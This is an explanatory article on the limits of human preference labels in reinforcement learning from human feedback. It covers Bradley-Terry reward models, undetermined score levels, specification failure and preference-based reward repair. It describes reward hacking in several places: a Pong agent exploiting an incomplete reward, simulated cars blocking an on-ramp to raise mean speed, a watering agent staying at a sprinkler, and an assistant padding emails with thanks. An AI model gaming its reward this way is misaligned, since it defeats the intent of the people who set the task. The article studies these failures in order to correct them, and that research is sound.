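# Limits of human feedback for detecting specification failure in reward learning

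## How preference labels become a reward, and what is fixed before labelling

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that high-reward actions become more likely. In chess, the reward is easy to supply because the rules determine who won. Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for a good email or a tactful answer, so reward learning estimates one from people's judgements. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two outputs, and developers fit a model to many such choices and then train the system to score highly on that model.

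Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave RLHF its modern form. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons of short video clips, in under an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to a wide range of written requests to produce InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI language models. Evaluators preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training, alongside training on example answers and training on rewards that a program can check, such as a correct solution to a maths problem. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, RLHF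 is used largely for style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a customer of an accounting-software company asks an AI assistant to "write an email renewing my subscription for another year." She is answering a renewal reminder out of habit. Her accountant moved her books to a different product last month, so she needs to send a cancellation instead.

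Developers first collect prompts, the requests to which the system will respond. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from what users had submitted to OpenAI's commercial service. They hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers to some of the prompts. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model produced several outputs for each new prompt.

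Suppose the model produces two emails for the subscription request. Email A is a short, courteous renewal. Email B is also a renewal, but rambles for four paragraphs and gets the plan's name wrong. An evaluator, the person whose judgement counts, reads both and picks A. The record "for this prompt, A is better than B" is a preference label. For InstructGPT, evaluators ranked 4 to 9 outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and they did this for about 33,000 prompts.

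Next comes the reward model, usually a language model with its last stage altered so that it gives out a single number for a prompt and an output. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives A the score $r_A$ and B the score $r_B$, the Bradley–Terry model sets the chance that an evaluator prefers A at

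$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2. Since $e^{-1.2}$ is about 0.30, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.30), or roughly 77%. Equal scores would give 50%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

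Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to give the highest possible probability to the choices evaluators made. Each label carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.26 for a label favouring A and 1.46 for a label favouring B, so repeated labels for B would bring the two scores together and then raise B's above A's. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to both emails changes none of them. The overall level of the scores is the least serious of several things the formula leaves undetermined.

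Human evaluators take no part in the last step, for which Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The system wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the system towards answers that scored well. The objective also penalised the system for drifting too far from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Some developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) covers, trains the system directly on the same kind of labelled pairs. It calculates the difference in score between two answers from how much more likely each has become than it was under the starting model.

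### What is already settled when labelling starts

The evaluator who preferred email A made one decision. Other people had made at least five before her.

The developers chose the prompts before labelling began. A request to write a renewal email enters the data as a writing task, and the evaluator assumes that the customer wants to renew. If the developers had deliberately collected requests that rest on a mistake, evaluators would have had a chance to reward an assistant for noticing one. Ouyang and colleagues found a related problem in their largest model, which sometimes accepted false premises in instructions. They suspected this was because few of their training prompts contained any.

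They also determined, less deliberately, the candidate set, which is the set of outputs the evaluator could choose between. These outputs usually come from the system in training or a close predecessor. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons used outputs from models that had learned to imitate the contractors' demonstrations. If the contractors answered requests for emails by writing the emails, the sampled outputs will mostly be emails too. An evaluator could rank nine responses to our customer, producing 36 comparisons, without seeing a cancellation notice or a reply asking whether she still uses the software.

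The criterion for judging clips or answers is also fixed before labelling, and evaluators receive it as written instructions. Christiano and colleagues told contractors judging clips from Enduro, a car-racing video game, to favour passing as many cars as possible. In a second experiment with the same game, the instructions were to favour staying level with the other cars and not passing them. A clip of the player's car passing three rivals would be preferred under the first instructions and rejected under the second, and both labels would be correct. Instructions can also have unintended effects. InstructGPT tended to hedge when a question had a fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told evaluators to reward epistemic humility, or admitting uncertainty where appropriate. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement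 Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) call the choice of instructions a layer of arbitrary choice and say they knew of no public research into its effects. Outsiders can rarely check these effects because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, laboratories don't normally release their detailed instructions.

Instructions also fix the permitted answers. The Enduro contractors could choose a clip, call a tie or click "can't tell", and the researchers left every "can't tell" out of the data. The annotation guide in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) offers A, B, a tie and "Both Fail", which is for pairs where neither response adequately addresses the request or both contain serious errors. "Both Fail" lets an evaluator reject a whole pair, but it would not help our customer much, because she asked for a renewal email and two error-free renewal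 emails would both address that request.

The fourth decision is what the evaluator sees. Her screen showed one request and two emails, but not the accountant's message from last month. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as a separate design choice. Whoever builds the interface picks a context, which determines what information is available and how people can respond to it. In the 2017 experiments, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors had instructions to judge only what they saw, ignoring how the player had got into its position. The robot tasks originally included a penalty for large turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed it because a person watching a video cannot see those forces and so could not be expected to have preferences about them. This was sensible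 for comparing learned rewards with true ones, but the labels would not have helped anyone who cared about wear on the joints.

Last, the developers decided what the reward model can represent. The set of objectives that a learner can represent and consider is its hypothesis space, and no number of labels can teach it an objective outside that space. For the Atari games, the reward model received four consecutive screen frames, so no reward it learned could depend on anything earlier. A language reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns one number, which, as Lambert notes, must combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else. Suppose a second customer types the same sentence but does want another year. If the reward model receives only that sentence and the email, it must give the same email the same score for both women. An evaluator who knew what each woman wanted and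 labelled accordingly would produce labels that the fitting procedure could not distinguish from inconsistent ones.

*Framing* refers to the task, the available outputs, the criterion and the view that evaluators work within. The hypothesis space is the corresponding limit on the learner. Both can change over time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production teams rarely run the pipeline only once, and they keep revising the prompts, policies and reward models. But a team needs a reason to revise the framing, and the most readily available evidence is the labels it has already collected.

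### Specification failure and its neighbours

A specification failure is the case in which the best output by the task as set is not what the people concerned wanted. One way to recognise it is to imagine everything downstream going perfectly. The evaluator never slips, the reward model reproduces her judgements exactly, and training finds the highest-scoring output there is. Our customer then receives a superb renewal email, and another year's bill. (Casper and colleagues use "misspecification" for something narrower, the mismatch between human values and any reward function that is supposed to stand for them.)

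Three other things can go wrong in the same pipeline, and from outside the results can look alike.

An evaluator may click B by mistake when A is better by her own criterion, perhaps because she is tired or paid per comparison. Developers expect such mistakes. Christiano and colleagues built in an assumption that one response in ten is random, and the InstructGPT evaluators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Independent mistakes average out as labels accumulate, but *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) presents evidence that some inconsistency in evaluators is systematic and does not average out.

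The system may instead exploit a flaw in its reward. In this case the criterion and the labels are sound, but the reward model has learned only part of what the labels expressed, and training leads the system to exploit what is missing. This happened in the 2017 experiments with the table-tennis game Pong. When the reward model learned only from labels gathered at the start of training (computed, in this test, from the game's true reward), the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. An assistant might similarly learn that thanking the supplier raises an email's score, and write an email containing only thanks, which the evaluator would reject if she saw it.

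In the remaining case, the rewards are correct throughout and the system still learns the wrong goal. Casper and colleagues explain that when the intended goal always coincides with something else during training, a system can learn to pursue that other thing instead, and do so competently. Suppose the developers repaired the subscription task so that every prompt included the customer's account history and the reward correctly favoured a cancellation whenever she had moved elsewhere. If all the histories in training happened to mark this with the word "inactive", the assistant may learn to look for that word. It would then fail the first customer whose record phrased things differently.

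Which of these cases applies depends on how the task was written down. If the instruction was "pick the better renewal email", the label for A is right and the specification is at fault. If it was "pick the response that best serves what the customer needs", and the labeller could see her accountant's message and had a cancellation among the candidates, choosing A would be an ordinary labelling mistake, although the click would be the same. Classifying the click requires knowing the criterion, what the labeller could see, and the candidate set, but of these a preference label records only the two outputs compared.

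The neighbouring failures also differ in practice because each produces a disagreement that someone can find without changing the task. A second evaluator overrules the first, an evaluator rejects an output that the reward model rated highly, or the assistant does badly on new prompts by the standard it was trained on. The renewal emails produce no such disagreement. The second evaluator also picks A, the reward model scores A higher, and the assistant writes excellent renewal emails for new customers. The labels are accurate, but the customer is still paying for software she has stopped using. Can labels given within a framing show that the framing is wrong, or can they only rank the outputs within it?

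## What a ranking leaves undetermined

The argument that labels can only rank is short. Its premises describe ordinary labelling practice:

1. A label compares only outputs in the candidate set.
2. The evaluator compares them by the criterion in her instructions.
3. The fitted reward model depends on the labels only through differences between the scores of outputs for the same prompt.

Every specification with the same differences between those outputs therefore fits the labels equally well, so more labels of the same kind will not help choose between them.

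The subscription evaluator never saw a cancellation notice, so her labels don't constrain the value of one. The reward model will still score a cancellation notice, but only by extrapolating from renewal emails. An objective that values the notice at +10 and one that values it at −10 agree on emails A and B.

The criterion given to evaluators also limits what their labels can reveal. If the instructions ask for the better renewal email, the evaluator will choose the same email whether the customer wants to renew or to cancel. Because that choice is equally likely in both cases, it cannot shift the odds between them. A developer who began by thinking that one in ten such customers wants to cancel should still think so after a thousand labels.

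The third premise needs some algebra. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ to prompt $x$, and add to it any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Because Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on the gap between two scores, the added amount cancels:

$$r'(x,A) - r'(x,B) = [r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Suppose the scores measure how much better off the customer is than if she had received nothing. If A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, both emails help her, and the chance that an evaluator prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If A is worth −3 and B is worth −4, both emails harm her, because sending either one costs her another year's bill. The difference is still 1, so the chance is still 0.73. Here the scores have shifted by $c(x) = −7$, and a developer could choose a different shift for every prompt in the data set without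 changing any prediction. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that only differences between these scores are meaningful.

Ranking more outputs does not determine the level of the scores. For a ranking of several answers, *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses a generalisation of Bradley–Terry in which the chance that an answer comes first is $e^{\text{score}}$ for that answer divided by the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all of them. Adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same factor, so the chance is unchanged whether the ranking covers two renewal emails or nine.

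This freedom is harmless for answering $x$, because the same email is best at either level. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates a lemma that two rewards differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal system under the full training procedure, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training only moves probability between answers to the same prompt, so adding the same bonus to every answer does not change their probabilities.

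Whether $x$ was the right task depends on whether the best available answer leaves the customer better off than no answer, or than an answer to some other request. This is a question about the level of the score itself. The labels are consistent with both 4 and −3, which imply opposite conclusions.

### The case that comparisons are enough

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. It concerns identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true objective. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate the theorem in terms of trajectories and returns in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A trajectory is a complete record of what happened, from the starting situation to the end, and its return is the total reward collected along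 the way. Suppose an evaluator compares every pair of possible trajectories, sees each one in full, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their returns. Her choice probabilities then determine the return of every trajectory, up to one constant added to all of them.

The proof starts by inverting the formula that turns a difference in return into a probability, so a probability $p$ gives a difference of $\log(p/(1-p))$. For example, a probability of 0.73 gives a difference of about 1. Once every difference is known, setting one trajectory's return to zero fixes all the others. The true returns may differ from these by a constant, but it shifts every return equally and so doesn't affect any decision. The comparisons therefore determine the best policy, meaning the best way of acting in every situation.

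This objection is serious because comparisons can do more than rank good and bad versions of one task. Suppose that in one trajectory a customer sends a courteous renewal and pays for another year of software she no longer uses, and in another she sends a cancellation and pays nothing. An evaluator who watched both in full would prefer the second, and enough such labels would reveal that writing the renewal was a mistake.

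The original argument does not apply to the theorem because the theorem assumes away the first two premises. Its candidate set contains every possible trajectory, and its evaluator judges by the true reward. It also allows comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, so only a single constant remains undetermined. In language-model labelling, the evaluator compares answers to the same prompt, which is their starting point. If the evaluator may compare only trajectories with the same starting point, the same proof leaves one undetermined constant per starting point, which is again $c(x)$.

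The theorem applies in practice only to the extent that real labelling meets its conditions, and real labelling falls far short of the coverage condition. "Every possible trajectory" includes anything with a non-zero chance of occurring under a policy that sometimes tries every action, whereas evaluators of language models see a handful of outputs per prompt. The learned reward is wholly unconstrained in situations that could not arise in training. Skalse and colleagues warn that if developers later change the task so that new situations become reachable, the learned reward in those situations will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

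The theorem also needs exact probabilities, and therefore many repetitions of each comparison, because a single choice of A is consistent with both a 55% and a 99% preference for A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two uses of the formula. A public arena that ranks chatbots had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in one comparison.

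A reward model partly overcomes this problem by learning from features of the text instead of estimating each answer separately, so a thousand labels on similar emails can stand in for a thousand repetitions of one label. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and some smoothness conditions, a neural network fitted this way recovers the true differences in score. The proof requires the noise in people's choices to follow the assumed formula.

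The theorem depends on that assumption more than it appears to. The evaluator's inconsistency reveals how strongly she prefers one trajectory to another, because she picks the worse one more often when the two are close in value. An evaluator who never makes a mistake gives less information. She prefers A every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 100, so her labels rank the trajectories but don't show how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues say that their result relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise. Lang and colleagues call the assumed structure false in practice, though they regard it as an optimistic simplification.

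*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a case where the frequency of a choice misleads about the size of the improvement. Evaluators will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both choices occur close to 100% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula assigns the two improvements about the same size.

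The evaluator also has to see everything that happened, which our subscription evaluator did not. And she has to be one person with one fixed reward, whereas developers pool labels from many people.

For specification failure, the theorem's most important condition is that the evaluator judges by the true reward, because her comparisons recover whatever reward she applies. If her instructions tell her to judge trajectories by the quality of the renewal email in them, unlimited comparisons will recover the renewal-email objective with perfect accuracy.

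### Three ways to pin down the level

A developer who accepts this might propose the small repair of collecting feedback in which $c(x)$ doesn't cancel.

Suppose evaluators may click "both are bad". One simple way to model that click is as a third option whose score is 0 for every prompt. If the two emails are worth 4 and 3, the chance of choosing it is $1/(1+e^{4}+e^{3})$, or about 1%. If they are worth −3 and −4, it is $1/(1+e^{-3}+e^{-4})$, or about 94%. A few clicks would distinguish these two situations, which no number of A-or-B labels could do. The option works because its score is the same for every prompt, so answers to different prompts can be compared with the same reference point. This requires evaluators to use the same threshold throughout and developers to fit a formula that includes the third option, which the ordinary pairwise formula lacks.

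Absolute ratings can also reveal errors that pairwise comparisons miss. If raters give A and B 4 and 3, a reward model that returns −3 and −4 is off by seven on each, so its squared error under ordinary regression is 49 per answer. Under pairwise training, its penalty would be the same as for a perfect match. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested how much this matters when developers use a reward model to select the best responses across many prompts, as they do when filtering training data. They trained otherwise matched models on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating, and another learned only the differences within prompts. Each then selected the top 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. In the larger of the two model sizes, the version without averages was slightly better at ordering answers to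 the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%) but worse at selecting across prompts, where the responses it chose had a mean rating 0.118 points lower.

In the same paper, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six published reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average score on separate responses to the same prompt. This changes no ranking within a prompt, but when the adjusted scores were used to select responses across prompts, the mean helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls were in models that had learned from pairwise preferences, whose training did not determine the overall level of scores on a prompt. A model can therefore learn a useful estimate of a quantity that its labels do not determine, presumably because a network that learns to mark down evasive answers on one prompt marks them down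 on others too.

The guess is hard to trust, however. On a second set of rated responses, people's ratings showed almost no systematic difference between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. A developer who finds that a pairwise reward model gives low scores to every answer to some prompt cannot tell from the pairwise labels whether the cause is a bad prompt or a quirk of the network.

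Ratings also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues note that people often don't know how to put a number on success, that raters agree with one another less on numbers than on comparisons, and that the order of presentation biases them. Coarse scales such as "bad, ok, good" are easier to use, but under conditions common in practice, the ranking learned from them can be the reverse of the true one.

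The remaining proposal is to compare across prompts, asking whether an answer to one request is better than an answer to another. The difference in scores then contains $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, which need not be zero. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry formula does not require the two outputs to share a prompt. They trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons of each kind, starting from six language models, and the cross-prompt versions were better at picking good answers from a large sample. The gain was greatest when the two answers to a single prompt would have been similar in quality, since such pairs are hard to label correctly.

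Another reward model supplied those labels, though, and it already had a number for every prompt and answer, so its scores were comparable across prompts by construction. The experiment did not test whether a person can make such comparisons, such as judging that a polite renewal email answers its request better than a competent lasagne recipe answers its own.

All three repairs undo the third premise, and they help a developer find prompts that need another look because every answer scores badly. But they recover only how well an answer meets the evaluator's criterion, as far as she can tell. She still has no reason to reject two polished renewals, and she will rate A at 4 out of 4 and may well prefer it to the lasagne.

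### Order without magnitude

Besides losing the level, rankings don't record how much better one output is than another. This makes them ordinal rather than cardinal feedback.

In an example from Casper and colleagues, evaluators always recognise an action of type A as worth 1. They recognise an action of type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and put it at 0. A therefore wins 60% of direct comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to that figure puts A ahead by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4, so training will favour A. Majority choice favours the option that does better in the typical case, and B's advantage comes from the cases where it does very well. Ratings would have put B first, even with the evaluators' oversights included, because the average value they assign is 4 for B and 1 for A. If B was in fact worth 10 in the cases where they missed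 its value, the loss from favouring A is even larger.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the problem remains even without noise in the labels, and that it isn't due to RLHF's particular way of using them. The paper treats a language model as a set of ready-made strategies and a mechanism that routes each query to one of them. Post-training changes the routing. There are far more queries than the model can distinguish, so it has to use one strategy for many different queries, even though that strategy suits some better than others. The paper assumes a labeller who can say without error which of any two strategies gives the better result on any query, and who can be asked any number of times.

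Take three queries that the model cannot distinguish and three strategies, with values that follow the pattern of an example in the paper:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The cautious strategy has the highest total but never ranks first. Standard RLHF behaves here like an election that awards two points for first place and one for second. The direct strategy wins with four points, ahead of the cautious strategy with three and the specialist with two. If each 0.9 were 0.1 instead, every ranking would stay the same, but the cautious strategy's total would fall to 0.3 and the direct strategy would be the best. Since the two cases produce identical labels, any method that uses only the labels must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong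 in one of them.

By the general theorem, for any pretrained model and any training method that uses only rankings, there is some objective on which the best achievable result beats the method's result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Informative noise does not necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues consider evaluators who prefer A with probability $u_A/(u_A+u_B)$, where $u$ is the value of each output. This is also a Bradley–Terry model, with values in place of exponentials. Values of 0.4 and 0.2 give a probability of two thirds, and so do values of 0.04 and 0.02, so the labels do not reveal how large the difference in value is. With this noise, the guaranteed shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of strategies.

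The theorem is a worst-case result. Every method fails on some objective, but that objective may not be one people care about. Zhao and colleagues argue that methods also fail on some objectives people do care about, using evidence about backtracking, in which a model stops to check and correct its own working. They chose 50 reasoning questions and, for each, two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both under the InstructGPT labelling instructions and when simply asked to pick the better response. Choosing the shorter of two correct answers is reasonable, but over many questions these choices train away a habit that catches errors. An AI annotator's preferences are weaker evidence than a person's, but the pattern fits the definition of a specification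 failure because each label is defensible and the fault lies in the decision to judge one answer to one question at a time.

The remedy may require only a small number of numerical judgements. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that the shortfall stays within a constant factor if the number of judgements grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. People can give these judgements by flagging especially poor responses or stating how strong a particular preference is. Zhao and colleagues say it is an open question how to collect and calibrate the judgements for a real system, and the numbers have to reflect what people actually value.

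Whitfill and Slocum point out that knowing which response a person prefers on each prompt is not enough to determine which model they prefer overall. Suppose one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another makes two small stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. A person who cared mostly about style and a person who cared mostly about safety could give identical labels on every prompt and still prefer different models. To measure how strong people's preferences were, Whitfill and Slocum asked them how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs, and labellers reported that naming a price added roughly 6–10% to the time each label took.

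In the most direct test, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for labellers to say which model they preferred overall. Training on the prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on the choices did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the prices favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and the choices 33%. The payments were hypothetical and the test was deliberately tiny, but both methods used the same people's judgments of the same responses.

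Even so, a price for moving from B to A measures a difference, so $c(x)$ cancels as before. Whitfill and Slocum's appendix shows that this problem would remain even if people could compare entire models, weighing everything each one would say to every prompt. Adding a bonus $b(x)$ to all the answers to prompt $x$ changes no preference between models, because every model has to answer $x$ and so receives the same bonus. If our customer would pay two dollars more for email A than for email B, both emails might be useful to her, or she might want neither. Asking what she would pay to have A sent, compared with sending nothing, would distinguish the two cases. But an evaluator answering on her behalf, with only the request to go on, would probably name a positive price.

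## When preference labels do expose a wrong specification

An ordinary choice between A and B can show that the stated objective is wrong if one candidate does what people wanted and the evaluator judges by what people wanted. A developer can arrange both conditions, and the argument that labels can only rank candidates then no longer applies.

The clearest cases come from tasks where an engineer has hand-written a proxy reward, an objective that stands in for what people want but may differ from it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, study an example in which a fleet of self-driving cars has to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The engineer wants short commutes for everybody, but she rewards the mean speed of all vehicles. A system trained on that reward learns to block the on-ramp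 with its own cars. Traffic already on the highway then runs at full speed because nobody can merge into it, while the drivers behind the fleet are stuck.

Suppose an evaluator compares a recording of the blocked ramp with one of ordinary driving and prefers ordinary driving. Mean speed ranks the blocked ramp higher, so her label contradicts the reward. The undetermined level $c(x)$ doesn't matter here, because both recordings start from the same traffic and the error is in the difference between their rewards.

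### Turning a contradiction into a correction

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It keeps the engineer's reward and adds a learned term:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

Here $s$ is the situation before a step, $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the situation afterwards. The correction $g$ is zero at the start, so the system first trains on the engineer's reward alone. The developers then record trajectories from the trained policy and from a reference policy they already have, such as a set of rules or an older policy. In the traffic task, the reference policy imitated a few demonstrations from a standard model of human driving. An evaluator compares trajectories from the two policies, the developers fit $g$ (a neural network) to all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats with the corrected reward.

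The labels alone don't determine where the correction should go. Suppose the proxy gives the blocked ramp a return of 10 and ordinary driving a return of 7. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a label for ordinary driving is then $1/(1+e^{3})$, or about 5%, and such a label carries a penalty of 3.05. Raising ordinary driving to 12 would cut the penalty to 0.13, and so would lowering the blocked ramp to 5. PBRR chooses between such repairs with a loss that has three terms:

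$$L(g) = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L^{+} + \lambda_2 L^{-}$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual penalty for failing to predict the labels, applied to the corrected reward. $L^{+}$ is the average of $g(A)^2+g(B)^2$ over the pairs that the original proxy and the evaluator ranked the same way, where $g(A)$ is the total correction over trajectory A. It discourages changes where the proxy was already right. $L^{-}$ is the average of $g^2$ for the preferred trajectory only, over the pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. In the traffic example, raising the reward for ordinary driving by 5 adds a penalty of 25 to $L^{-}$, while lowering the reward for the blocked ramp by 5 adds none, so the correction lowers the blocked ramp's reward.

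Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this asymmetry because hand-written rewards tend to fail by giving too much reward. For example, an agent in a racing game may loop through checkpoints to collect points and never finish the race. Lowering the reward for the exploit also lets the system find a better policy than the reference policy, whereas raising the reward for ordinary driving would teach the cars to copy it. Some proxies give too little reward instead, so the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate.

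### How well the repair works

The tests used four simulated tasks in which optimising the stated reward is known to go wrong.

| Task | Proxy reward | What the trained system did | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Mean speed of all vehicles | Blocked the on-ramp | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Tomatoes that look watered | Stayed at a sprinkler that makes them look watered | 361 |
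| Insulin dosing | Low cost of treatment | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Health and economic outcomes, without the political cost of lockdowns | Kept tight restrictions when few people were infected | 6,241 |

The label counts are square numbers because each round compares every trajectory sampled from one policy with every trajectory sampled from the other. For traffic, each policy had 19 sampled trajectories.

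One baseline learned a reward from labels alone, as Christiano and colleagues did. Another trained on the uncorrected proxy without labels, while keeping the system close to the reference policy. A third came from *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), which also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but fits it with the ordinary loss and compares only trajectories from the system in training. The remaining baselines combined these ideas.

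After two rounds of labels, PBRR was well ahead of every baseline on three of the tasks. On traffic, it was level with a baseline that learned from labels alone and also had trajectories from the reference policy among its candidates. PBRR's final policies outperformed the reference policy on the true objective in all four tasks. In reruns with nine random seeds, PBRR significantly outperformed every baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic, and no baseline significantly outperformed it after labelling began.

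The tomato task shows why starting from a flawed reward can be better than starting from none. One system learned from labels alone. In many of the pairs among the 1,800 labels it was trained on, the preferred trajectory visited more tomatoes. The system learned to reward every entry to a tomato's square, when only the first visit should have counted, so it stayed in a single square. PBRR started from a proxy reward that already gave credit for watering, and the proxy's main fault was the sprinkler. This advantage disappears if the starting reward carries no information about the task. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a randomly generated reward, PBRR did not reach near-optimal performance.

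The correction also depends on the loss. Without $L^{+}$ and $L^{-}$, the corrected reward was too high for whatever the reference policy did, and the agent followed that policy's route to a few tomatoes and neglected the others.

There is also a theoretical guarantee that, if labels are noiseless and several other idealised assumptions hold, the trained policy will be at least as good as the reference policy by the true objective once it stops changing. But it may stop improving before it reaches the best possible policy. For example, the cars might stop blocking the ramp and adopt a style that is better than ordinary driving but much worse than the best possible. Every new comparison with ordinary driving would then favour the trained policy, as the reward predicts, so the labels would give no further reason to change it.

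### Who supplied the labels

A program, rather than a person, generated all of these labels. It computed each trajectory's return under the true objective and drew a label from the Bradley–Terry formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that this is standard practice and that paying experts for so many judgements would be too expensive.

The simulated evaluator knew the real aim, saw everything relevant to it and weighed it all correctly. A person doing the pandemic task would have to compare two histories of 192 lockdown decisions each and give due weight to political cost, which the proxy's designer left out. The experiment therefore shows that labels containing the missing information can repair the reward, but not whether people would put that information into their labels.

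Simulated evaluators also differ from people in how they choose. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model based on regret, or how far behaviour falls short of the best available, fits people's choices between clips better than one based on summed rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly compared whole trajectories, partly because summed rewards predict human choices less well when the segments are short. They also tested noisier labels on the tomato task. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but doubling the noise lowered performance. Doubling it would, for example, reduce evaluators' accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%.

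### Experiments with people

Cao and colleagues had five volunteers give 400 labels on pairs of animations of a simulated robot arm opening a window. The starting reward depended only on the distance between the robot's hand and the object it had to move, so it gave no credit for opening the window. A robot trained on this reward, corrected with the volunteers' labels, learned faster and succeeded more often than one whose reward came from labels alone. The volunteers also saw each clip's total reward, displayed as a "soft reference", so they had more information than the robot's movements alone.

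That starting reward was incomplete but still led the robot towards the task. In a harsher test with computed labels, Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a sensible reward, so that it penalised progress. The robot failed when trained on the reversed reward alone, but reached a 100% success rate with the correction.

In a second group of experiments, people's labels help an engineer check a reward she is writing. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for how well a reward matches a person's rankings. If there are no ties, the score is the fraction of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. Eleven practitioners were asked to choose the better of two rewards for a small simulated world. They chose correctly 93% of the time with the score and 65% without it. The "expert" ranking behind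 the score was again computed from the true measure of success.

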